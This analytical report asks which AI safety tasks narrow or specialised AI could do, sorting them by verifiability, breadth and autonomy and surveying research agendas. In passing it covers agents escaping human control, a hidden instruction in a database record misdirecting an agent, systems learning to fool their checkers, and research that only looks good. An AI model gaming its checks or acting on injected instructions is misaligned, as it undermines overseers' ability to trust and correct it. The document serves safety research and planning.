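# Which AI safety tasks could specialised systems do? Sorting the work by verifiability, breadth and required autonomy

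## What is being sorted, and what "specialised" can mean

AI safety work is the research, engineering and planning meant to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Some of it concerns how AI systems work inside and whether they will do what their makers want. The rest concerns society's defences, such as secure software and fast vaccine development, which would limit the damage if someone used AI as a weapon. There is a lot of this work and AI could help with it, but people disagree about which kind of AI could do it, because the systems most able to help may be the ones they fear.

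A general model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from broad data and can attempt most intellectual tasks. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Leading AI companies are now combining the two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake, because nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour, and a very capable agent with the wrong goals could escape human control for good. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. It could serve as a tool for scientists, vet the actions that agents propose, and help researchers study how to build more capable AI safely.

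In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, and to let industry build what he calls Tool AI. He argues that physics does not need an artificial physicist, because human physicists would gladly use better tools. He also expects such tools to help people govern powerful AI.

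Both proposals rule out general agents, so they depend on other systems, or people, doing the safety work that those agents would have done. If a decisive part of that work needs a general agent, the plan would require what it forbids. How much this matters depends on the time available. Aguirre accepts that his course would delay some benefits and thinks the delay is worth it. Slow human work is tolerable if everyone halts, but much less so if a competitor keeps building.

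### Five kinds of work and three properties

Published lists of safety work are long, but five kinds give a fair spread.

- Software hardening means finding and repairing flaws in programs before attackers can use them.
- Pathogen detection and countermeasures means noticing a new disease agent early and designing tests, drugs and vaccines against it.
- Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.
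- Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.
- Policy analysis means working out what a law, treaty or institution would do in practice, and which one to adopt.

Three properties of a task affect what kind of AI could do it. The first, verifiability, is how reliably, cheaply, quickly and safely someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. A newly cut key can be checked by trying it in the lock, whereas checking advice about which career to take up uses years that the person can't get back.

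A task's breadth is the number of fields of knowledge that must be considered together to do it. Wiring and plumbing a house takes two trades, but the electrician and the plumber can mostly work separately. Deciding whether an elderly parent can keep living alone draws on medicine, money, law and the layout of the home, and each answer affects the others.

Required autonomy is the least freedom of action with which a task can be done well. Proofreading a letter requires almost none, because the proofreader only has to read the text and return corrections. Finding a lost dog requires a good deal, because each step depends on what the last one turned up. A system may have more autonomy than its task requires, so the fact that an agent did a piece of work does not prove that the work needed an agent.

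### Three things called "narrow"

People use "narrow" and "specialised" for at least three different arrangements. In the oldest usage, they mean a specialised model, which learns a single domain and is of little use outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI in roughly this way and gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. Aguirre adds that a strong chess program may find moves no human could foresee, but it will not do anything except play chess.

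*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a recent example, a model that reads a Portuguese court communication and, for each question about it, returns a probability for every admissible answer without generating text. The organisation that runs the model keeps its data in house, controls the versions and costs, and can test the properties it relies on. But it needs a separate training pipeline for each domain, and the developers concede that a general-purpose model is better for decisions theirs wasn't trained to make.

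Much of the safety of narrow models comes from the conditions under which people build them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, lists these as bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs and earlier research in the same domain. Giving a general model a single job does not by itself create these conditions. The paper recommends a narrow tool wherever one is workable, but acknowledges that in many cases none will be, because the data are missing, the task is too new or development costs too much.

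The boundary of a "domain" is less settled than the chess example suggests. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, is the usual example of narrow AI. Aguirre lists it as such, and Bengio and colleagues give protein-structure prediction as a clear case of a narrow system that outdoes people. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also has Bengio as first-named author, classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to various other tasks, such as predicting where small molecules bind to a protein. That classification is reasonable for some purposes. When the question is which systems could do the safety work, however, AlphaFold 3 belongs with the specialised models, because it cannot draft a treaty or debug an operating system.

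*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, counts a system as narrow if people must re-prompt, fine-tune or retrain it whenever its setting changes in a way that matters. By that standard, most foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different applications, are narrow too. The definition usefully draws attention to whether people or the system itself does the adapting. But it makes the claim that narrow AI could do safety work nearly trivial, since today's chatbots would count as narrow.

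A specialised model may also get its skills from a general one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes small models for single domains such as organic chemistry, with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers could fine-tune them from existing general models such as Llama and have stronger models write the training material. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that a safe general system could generate data for a narrow one, in a domain chosen to exclude skills such as persuasion and hacking. Testing is needed to tell whether a model produced this way counts as specialised, because that depends on what it can still do after training.

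There is some evidence that narrow skills may depend on broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small neural network learned an artificial task composed of four simpler ones. It learned much faster and more reliably when the training data also included the simpler tasks. The paper leaves open how strongly this holds for real work, and gives self-driving cars as a domain where developers need no broad corpus of text. Aguirre draws a different lesson from the same example, that a car reliable enough for the road seems to need a wide understanding of the world. If some narrow skills do depend on broad training, a ban on all general models would cut off one source of specialised models, while a ban only on general agents would not.

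The second arrangement is a specialised system, meaning software built for one kind of job, often around a general model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) sorts agents by the range of tasks they support. Claude Code, which edits files, runs commands and accesses the internet, is general-purpose, while other agents serve a single domain. In both kinds, a language model decides at each step whether to call a tool or reply in text. A domain-specific agent is narrow as a product, in its instructions, its tools and the requests it supports, but its model may know a great deal that is irrelevant to the job.

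The third arrangement is a general model with few permissions. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an "assistant agent" that can read articles, extract data and guide a user through a complicated website, but has no tool for clicking, typing or opening a tab. It comes close to an answer-only system, which returns an output to a person and takes no action itself. The paper presents this as a form of specialisation, which it is in a sense, but the limit lies in the software around the model. An engineer could quickly turn the system into an ordinary agent by adding the missing tools.

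Bengio and colleagues distinguish between two ways to reduce a system's danger: limiting what it knows and limiting what it can do. They call the actions open to a system its affordances, and compare a system with none to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Few real systems are so confined, since even a model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) can affect the world through the people who read its output. Withholding tools also does not remove any goals the model may have picked up in training, which is why their Scientist AI is meant to have no goals. They warn that a user could turn even that system into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the result of each action.

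### An invented example

Suppose a public-health laboratory wants early warning of new viruses in sewage, and three suppliers make offers. Alder offers a specialised model trained only on genetic sequences, which takes a fragment and returns a score for how little it resembles any known virus. Birch offers a monitoring system built around a general model. The system reads the day's sequencing results, searches public databases and emails hospitals when something looks wrong. Cedar offers a general model in a chat window with no tools, where a virologist can paste a sequence and ask for an opinion.

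Alder's product is most likely to fail silently, by giving a low score to a virus unlike anything in its training data. It cannot email or persuade anyone, but a person designing a virus could use the score to check whether the design would escape detection by the laboratory. Aguirre makes a similar exception in his scheme for an expert virology system, which he says should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Birch's product combines broad knowledge with a way of acting on it, so a hostile instruction hidden in a database record might make it send a false alarm to forty hospitals. Cedar's product cannot send anything, but it can be wrong in fluent, persuasive prose, and a malicious user could ask it for a very different kind of help with the same virus.

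Suppose that all three do well. The laboratory plants fifty unfamiliar sequences in a test, and Alder's model flags forty-five. That is good evidence about how well the model scores fragments, but no evidence about whether Birch's system writes sensible alerts. Birch's system then runs for a year without a false alarm, which suggests that a general model can work safely inside a bounded product. It does not suggest that the laboratory could have managed without a general model, so it does not show that "narrow AI is enough". Finally, an audit finds that Cedar's model has no route to the network, but this is not evidence about whether the model's opinions are any good.

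One system's failure also does not mean that the other would fail. If Alder's model had missed half the planted sequences, Birch's system might still have caught them by looking up facts that no genetic sequence contains.

### Why the unit is the subtask

The names of fields cause a similar confusion, because one name can cover several quite different tasks. In a single week, an interpretability researcher may do three of them. One is to write a short description of what makes some part of a model active, then test it by predicting when that part will respond to new text, which provides a ready check on the work. Another is to trace which parts of the model produce a particular behaviour, which takes a series of experiments, each chosen based on the results of the last. A third is to decide whether all the findings together show that the model has no hidden aims. That decision can't be checked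 against a known answer, and it draws on nearly everything the researcher knows about how models learn.

The other four fields divide in the same way. A repair to a program that crashes on a known input is easier to check than a judgement about whether the program's whole design is safe to rely on. Predicting the shape of a viral protein is a problem within one science, whereas planning a vaccination campaign also involves factories, money and public trust. An analyst can find out in a few minutes which countries have signed a treaty, but whether a new treaty would hold may stay uncertain for decades. Within alignment research, raising a model's score on an agreed test is a different task from deciding whether the test measures anything that matters.

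A claim such as "AI can do interpretability" is therefore too broad to be right or wrong. This report sorts subtasks, which are pieces of work small enough that a single judgement of verifiability, breadth and required autonomy fits the whole piece. An experiment on one subtask is evidence about that subtask, and about others only where there is some reason to think they are similar.

When AI safety is divided into subtasks, it is easy to list the ones that separate neatly and forget the work of choosing which to attempt, noticing when two results conflict, and deciding what they mean together. These are also subtasks, and they are often broad and hard to check, so leaving them out makes the field look more suitable for specialised systems than it is.

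## Published lists of safety and defence work for AI

Several organisations have published lists of safety work that AI might help with. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, covers uses of AI that could help humanity avoid extinction or another permanent catastrophe. It sorts them into three clusters, based on the steps people would have to take: work out what problems are coming, agree on what to do, and do it.

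Epistemic applications help people see problems coming. They include forecasting tools, systems that check facts or rate how truthful other systems are, and AI for philosophy, which would help people think through moral questions or tackle the questions itself. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. Examples are automated negotiation, automated checking of treaties, and monitoring that could show whether someone is building a weapon without exposing everything else they do. Risk-targeted applications deal with particular dangers. Forethought's examples are automated safety research, better information security, and systems that stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses or detect an outbreak early.

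The argument for working on these tools now is mostly about timing. If a tool for spotting engineered viruses would otherwise arrive a few months after the ability to engineer them, speeding it up by half a year would make it arrive first, which could matter a great deal. Anyone can also speed up a useful tool without the wide agreement that is often needed to delay a dangerous one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these tools.

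They acknowledge that some of the tools could do harm. Better coordination might help a small group take power and keep it, and a tool for making binding commitments could help an extortionist. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that automating research in one field may help automate it in others, and so speed up AI development as a whole. Negotiation tools seem less likely to have this effect.

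The appendices also separate applications of AI from paradigms, the underlying ways of building it. For example, building agents from language models joined by readable software is one paradigm, and training them end to end is another. The main list covers applications, so an entry such as "forecasting tools" could mean a specialised model, a specialised system containing a general model, or an agent.

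### Choosing tasks to automate

Forethought advises people who want to automate some of their own work on which tasks to choose. A good task is worth scaling up, which rules out rare or one-off jobs. It is also self-contained, with clear inputs and outputs, and within reach of AI systems.

These criteria overlap only partly with verifiability, breadth and required autonomy. A self-contained task is usually less broad, because someone can hand it over without the rest of the problem. But a clear output may still be hard to check. The answer to "How likely is a war between these two countries before 2040?" is a single number, but nobody can check it for years. The criteria also leave out autonomy. Searching for a lost dog easily meets the second criterion, even though the searcher may have to make many decisions alone.

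Some of Forethought's own applications meet the criteria much better than others. Fact-checking is frequent, and a claim can usually be separated from its context. A negotiation between rival AI companies about slowing down would be rare and would involve almost everything the companies do. But one application may contain many tasks. A negotiation tool could compare drafts and find conflicting clauses, two tasks that fit the criteria well, and leave the bargaining to people.

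Forethought wants someone to build tests for tasks that lack a good one. A metric gives developers a target and can let a system learn quickly without human marking, as AlphaGo did when it learned the board game Go by playing against itself. This assumes that people can make a task more verifiable, which is often right. But the new test may measure something easier than the original task. For example, a negotiation benchmark could record whether the parties to simulated talks were satisfied, but that would not be enough to tell whether a real treaty would hold.

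### Research agendas and funding calls

Other lists start from the AI systems that need to be made safe. In May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries met at a conference in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. They had recently made resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention was not enough. Their tasks range from filtering weapons-related biology out of training data to patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They did not cover policy research.

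The Singapore participants made remarks relevant to all three properties, but did not rate every item by them. On verifiability, they warned that experiments on training data are expensive and slow to give feedback. On breadth, they said that studying AI's effects on society takes several disciplines. On autonomy, they suggested that a system that isn't itself an agent could vet what an agent is about to do. They used Aguirre's distinction between autonomy, generality and intelligence to sort AI systems, not research tasks.

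DARPA, the US military's research agency, and two civilian bodies published *AI Forge* (2026), a list of challenges for university teams. It covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The list draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. One challenge is to find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the system. Another is to build closed environments that provably confine an agent.

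AI Forge also contains the clearest statement about checkability in any of these lists. Its challenge on AI systems that do science separates outputs that people can verify, such as code, proofs and experiments, from explanations, causal accounts and research judgements. DARPA wants better ways to assess both kinds of output, and ways to test whether automated judges are reliable. It treats this assessment as a research problem and does not use the distinction to sort its other challenges.

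AI Forge often uses the words "verifiable" and "agentic", but mostly to describe the systems that researchers are to study and contain. How much autonomy the researchers' own AI tools need is a separate matter. For example, a team could study a very autonomous agent with a program that only reads the agent's logs.

*Our priority research areas*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work differently, into two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then breaks these into questions for particular academic disciplines, ordered roughly from theory to experiment. The questions are part of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists.

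UK AISI's alignment team finds its questions by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and looking for gaps in each sketch. The institute expects many of these gaps to become well-defined subproblems within existing fields. This is a practical way to reduce breadth, because a mathematician could work on one subproblem without mastering the rest of AI safety. Someone still has to write the sketch and later judge whether the solved subproblems close the gap, and those tasks remain broad.

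Funders tend instead to choose projects that nobody else will pay for soon enough. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US nonprofit, invited experts to propose things America should build before advanced AI arrives. The resulting collection, *The Launch Sequence*, contains 16 proposals, including a plan to remove a common class of memory errors from open-source software. The first principle in its foreword, *Preparing for Launch* by Fist, Burga and Hwang, is that people should take advantage of AI's "jagged frontier", meaning that AI does well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder. This comes close to choosing tasks by their suitability for AI, but it doesn't specify which tasks are suitable.

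IFP now has an open call for more projects. Several would make other work easier to automate, such as benchmarks and training environments for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. For alignment, IFP asks for "investigator agents" that uncover the aims a model has picked up in training, and for agents that monitor other models. It doesn't argue that only agents could do these jobs.

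The OpenAI Foundation's grants for AI resilience cover a wider range of work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people as the four initial areas, and says more than $130 million in grants is close to completion. He favours biological defences that work against any pathogen, because people could misuse advanced AI to help create many kinds of biological threat.

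### The lists compared

| List | Purpose | Tasks named | Remarks on checkability, breadth or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Speed up AI applications that reduce existential risk | Forecasting, fact-checking, philosophy, negotiation, treaty verification, safety research, information security, pathogen monitoring | Prefers self-contained tasks with clear outputs; wants new evaluation schemes; touches on autonomy in suggesting that AI might enforce treaties |
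| Singapore conference, May 2026 | Agree on priorities for technical safety research | Risk evaluation, data filtering, interpretability, monitoring, faster patching, DNA screening, incident response | Occasional remarks on all three, with no rating of each task |
| DARPA | Guide university research for national security | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness | Separates verifiable outputs from subjective reasoning in one challenge |
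| UK AISI | Draw many disciplines into alignment and control | Discipline-specific questions, from theory to experiment, including interpretability and the design of evaluations | Expects many gaps to become subproblems within existing fields |
| IFP | Find projects that markets will not build in time | Formal verification, secure hardware, air disinfection, model evaluation, investigator agents, national security analysis | Wants benchmarks for formal verification; specifies agents for some alignment work |
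| Zaremba | Direct the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Biological defence, cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people | None |

All six lists include alignment or control. Four include biological defence and four include cyber defence, and funders that focus on a single field also request such work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity comes from a team that expects to direct over $100 million in a year. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Five of the six lists include better evaluation of AI models. Four name interpretability, and IFP's investigator agents would do similar work.

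Philosophy and automated negotiation appear only in Forethought's list. Only IFP proposes AI tools for intelligence briefings and other national security analysis, and a clearinghouse for weak signs of bioterrorism. Those analytical tools are about as close as the lists come to policy analysis, which the Singapore participants deliberately left out. The lists therefore mention the broad work that is hardest to check least often. This may be because a funder can more easily write a call for a software tool than for good judgement, but the lists don't establish this.

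The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because some people are involved in more than one list. IFP's advisory panel includes Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the chair and the chief executive of ARIA, a British research funder that also backs The Alignment Project.

Absence from a list is hard to interpret too. A task might be missing because it is unimportant, or because a company is already spending heavily on it. IFP considers only projects that the market or existing policy would not deliver in time, and The Alignment Project chose areas it thinks safety researchers underrate.

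These lists are good evidence of what informed people want done, but not that a specialised system could do it, because listing a task doesn't test any system on it. The entry "monitoring for pandemic pathogens" fits both Alder's narrow model for scoring sequences and Birch's system for emailing hospitals equally well. Some entries may hardly involve AI. Cleaner indoor air would slow an engineered virus whether or not AI helped design the filter, and a nasal spray that blocks infection needs laboratory and clinical work whatever software its inventors use.

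### Attempts to score the tasks

A search found no published work that scores safety tasks on verifiability, breadth and required autonomy together. The closest is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. In the survey, 53 experts rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance (the likelihood that work in the area would significantly reduce harm) and tractability (the extent to which $10 million could bring significant progress). The researchers encouraged the experts to rate only the areas they knew, so the scores for two areas may come from different people.

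Tractability is a poor substitute for the three properties. An area can be tractable because $10 million would hire the few people who know how to make progress in it, even if their work is broad and no AI system could do it. It can also be intractable for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as the price of equipment. The survey could help funders decide where to spend money, but a high score would not help them choose between buying a specialised model and hiring a researcher.

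Two papers from 2026 focus on the cost or difficulty of checking. According to one of them, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people can safely automate a task only if the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying the result each fall below a threshold. Protein folding and mathematical proofs do well on this test because people can check an answer without understanding how the system found it. The paper's examples of failure include thalidomide, because chemists could make the drug before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The condition applies to work in general, and the paper does not use it to score a list of safety tasks.

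*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how hard safety work is to supervise, but not how broad the work is. It argues that some alignment tasks will produce systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do the work, and that the agents' errors are likely to be harder to find.

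## How to measure verifiability, breadth and required autonomy

Verifiability has four separately measurable parts: how often the checker makes mistakes, how much effort checking takes compared with producing the output, how long it takes to learn whether the output was right, and whether the test is safe to run.

### How often wrong outputs get through

A checker is whatever determines whether an output is accepted, such as a software test, a laboratory assay or a human reviewer. Rejecting a correct output wastes work, but accepting a wrong one is usually worse because people then rely on it.

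Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and s the share of those correct outputs that the checker accepts. Let f be the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. The chance that an accepted output is correct is then:

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are correct (p = 0.3), and the checker accepts 285 of those (s = 0.95). If it also accepts 35 of the 700 wrong outputs (f = 0.05), an accepted output has a 0.89 chance of being correct (285 of 320). If it instead accepts 210 of the wrong outputs (f = 0.30), that chance falls to 0.58, even though the checker still rejects 70% of the wrong outputs.

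A checker that is good enough for easy problems may be inadequate for hard ones. If f is 0.05 and the system gets only 5% of its outputs right, about half of the accepted outputs will be wrong.

Testers can estimate f by planting known mistakes and counting how many get past the checker. They need to plant many, because even if the checker catches all of fifty planted mistakes, f could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. For some tasks, nobody knows the right answer well enough to plant a mistake, so f stays unknown.

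Optimising against the checker makes all this worse, and the simplest way to do it is to keep submitting answers. If a system can't solve a problem but can submit fifty independent attempts to a checker with f = 0.05, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Training can also raise f. In the example with f = 0.05, 11% of the accepted outputs were wrong in ways that the checker misses. If developers train the system to produce more outputs like the accepted ones, it will learn those mistakes along with the correct answers, and it will learn them faster if fooling the checker is easier than solving the problem. If f rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0.3, the chance that an accepted output is correct falls to 0.31, hardly better than with no checker. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this "Goodhart's collapse", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being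 a good one once it becomes a target.

An AI checker costs little to run, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. The economics paper represents this with a "correlation penalty", which it assumes to be large but does not measure. *ZGCM-1* (2026), by the ZGCM Team, reports some practical experience of the problem. It describes a small language model that researchers in China built with a lot of help from AI agents. The team also used language models to help write and refine a diagnostic test of 2,503 short problems. The team found that models working alone could repeat earlier assumptions or miss errors they shared, so human experts had to settle disagreements and approve changes.

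### What checking costs

Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works (though not whether it is secure). Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some take far longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

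Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. This is worthwhile when many outputs will go through the same tests, but less so for a one-off decision.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when checks are fast, can be run many at a time, track quality closely, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and cites the many benchmarks that AI has already solved. But he says that benchmarks without most of these features would struggle to become popular, so success on popular benchmarks is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

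People disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes most of its author's disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question. Christiano reportedly thinks that solutions are generally easy to verify. Sorting tasks doesn't require settling the general question, because we can compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing for each task.

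The comparison can also change when production gets faster. Monperrus observes that AI can now generate a scientific paper in minutes, while each submission still takes hours of reviewers' time. He advises "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and proposes automated checking. That would solve the time problem, but the reliability of the reviews would then depend on the checker's false acceptance rate.

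In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the condition for safe automation consists of two inequalities:

c_A < w and c_H < B

Here c_A is the cost of having AI do the task, and w is what the time of a human who could do it is worth. c_H is the cost for a person to verify the result. B is the verification budget, meaning the most that someone would pay for the check, or the economic value of the task. The paper breaks down the two costs as follows:

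c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

H is the task's "information entropy", which is roughly how much someone would have to measure to solve it. K_C is the available computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is private knowledge such as a company's own records. So AI gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow. In the formula for checking, t_fb is the delay before the true result is known, and S_nm is the checker's experience. Experienced people check faster, but their wage, w, is also higher. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice and charges three times as much per hour, the expert's check costs 50% more.

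The most worrying tasks in this scheme are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company may automate them anyway if it gains from the output while others bear most of the losses. This matters for safety work because a bad result could harm millions of people who have no say in how much the company spends on verification.

The condition covers whether someone has the resources to find out the truth, but it has no separate term for how often a check gives the wrong answer. A task could appear to meet the condition because its check takes almost no resources, even if f is 0.9. The condition is therefore best used together with the acceptance formula.

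### Delay and danger

The economics paper counts delay as a cost even if the check takes little work, because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake. A compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer to run, can report an error in milliseconds, while an investment in a new company may take years to succeed or fail.

Delay also limits how much an AI system can practise. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that a good training environment lets the system start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive a reward for doing well. Developers can often shorten the delay by rewarding an early sign of success instead of the final outcome, but this raises the error rate because the early sign may be misleading.

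Some tasks depend on tests that are too dangerous to run even once. A researcher at UK AISI calls these tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues. The note describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients would show directly whether it works, but could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

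The trade-off is easier to manage in some fields than in others. Someone training an AI to make money could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising the value of a company. The risks grow at each step, but a reckless developer could still learn something from real outcomes. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the system. Asking reviewers whether alignment research looks good would be safer, but a system trained on their answers might learn to produce research that only looks good.

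The note suggests that this could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research, where good ideas eventually raise benchmark scores. If so, capabilities might advance faster than alignment even if alignment is solvable in principle. A lot depends on how much we can learn about far more capable models from experiments on today's. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with only small gaps between successive models, which would make tests on current models more informative. The note has no data to settle this and says it contains little that is new, but it does raise a question the other measures miss, which is whether a test should be run at all, even if it is accurate, cheap and quick.

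### Counting fields and swapping models

Counting the fields a task involves is a quick way to measure breadth, but the result depends on how finely someone divides up knowledge. Designing a vaccine could count as one field (medicine) or as five (virology, immunology, protein chemistry, statistics and manufacturing). A count also doesn't distinguish fields that affect each other from fields that people can handle separately, such as wiring and plumbing.

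A stronger test is to replace a general model with a specialised one at equal budget and measure how the results change. If they stay the same or improve, the task counts as narrow. If they get much worse, the task probably uses knowledge that the specialised model lacks. The budget should include training as well as running costs, since otherwise a large model could do better just because someone spent more on it. The replacement must be a specialised model, not a specialised system that contains a general one.

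The results in *ZGCM-1* give a rough idea of how this would work. The model has 7.4 billion parameters, and its developers concentrated on mathematics and on searching for information with tools. They compared it with Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. When asked to find a particular function in a compiled program, given only a description of what the function does, ZGCM-1 found 31 out of 50 and Qwen3-8B found 6. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, ZGCM-1 scored 74% and Qwen3-8B 85%. Replacing the general model with the more focused one therefore helped a lot with the function search and did some harm on the exam.

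But two much larger general models each found 38 of the 50 functions, so replacing either with ZGCM-1 would mean finding fewer, although with only 50 problems the gap could be due to chance. The comparison with Qwen3-8B isn't a proper test either, because the two models were matched in size but not in training budget. ZGCM-1 is also only partly specialised, since it was trained on a broad mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers.

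The swap test has limits even when the budgets match. Poor results might mean that the task is broad, or that nobody has built a good specialised model for it yet. The test also needs a way to score results, so it works worst on tasks that are hard to verify. For those tasks, people may have to count fields and ask whether specialists could do the parts separately instead.

### Levels of autonomy

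Existing scales can be used to measure autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts one from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from level zero, where a system can do only what a person dictates, to level five. The ZGCM Team uses a similar scale for AI agents in research.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | *ZGCM-1* |
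|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does one task automatically; a person directly oversees the rest | Helps with single steps; people run the work |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; a person stays engaged and ready to take over | Follows set procedures; people handle exceptions |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Adapts routine work; people approve important decisions |
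| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; a person keeps oversight for when they don't hold | Plans, acts and tries again within goals that people set |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also chooses research goals and coordinates the stages of research |

The scales differ most at the top. Level 5 means that nobody oversees the system in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but that the system sets its own goals in the ZGCM Team's. An agent that chose its own research questions while a person watched everything it did could therefore reach level 5 on the ZGCM Team's scale but not on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

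Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate autonomy from "efficacy", which is how much a system can affect its surroundings. A financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that makes them. They distinguish between simulated environments, environments where the system acts only through people, and physical ones. This helps in judging danger, because a system with a lot of freedom inside a simulation may do less harm than one with a little freedom in a hospital.

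Both scales describe how much autonomy a system has. Measuring how much a task requires would mean giving the same system progressively less freedom until its work suffered. It could start by acting freely within set limits, then ask for approval at important steps, and finally only return answers for a person to act on. A fair trial would have to account for how long approvals take, since a slow approval could ruin work that would otherwise need little freedom.

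Nine core contributors from the ZGCM Team each rated how autonomously AI worked on 11 kinds of task in their project, and the team then agreed on a level for each. Running and monitoring experiments reached level 4, as did deployment engineering (getting a finished model to run reliably for users). Designing the model's architecture and designing learning algorithms reached only level 2, and no contributor rated either above level 3. The other seven were rated level 3.

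These ratings are evidence of what the team thought AI agents could take on, but they don't show that algorithm design requires little autonomy. A person who designs algorithms may need a lot of freedom to follow up surprising results, and the low rating may only mean that the agents weren't yet good enough to be given that freedom. The team also didn't test whether running experiments would have gone as well with a person approving each step.

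### Why task length measures something else

People often use task length to gauge how autonomous AI has become. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents a set of software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, or that anyone should leave it alone for that long.

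The measure is useful for following progress but has several weaknesses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimate for each model shifted somewhat, though usually within the earlier margin of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the rate of growth was robust, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were not robust, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

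Equal increases in task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

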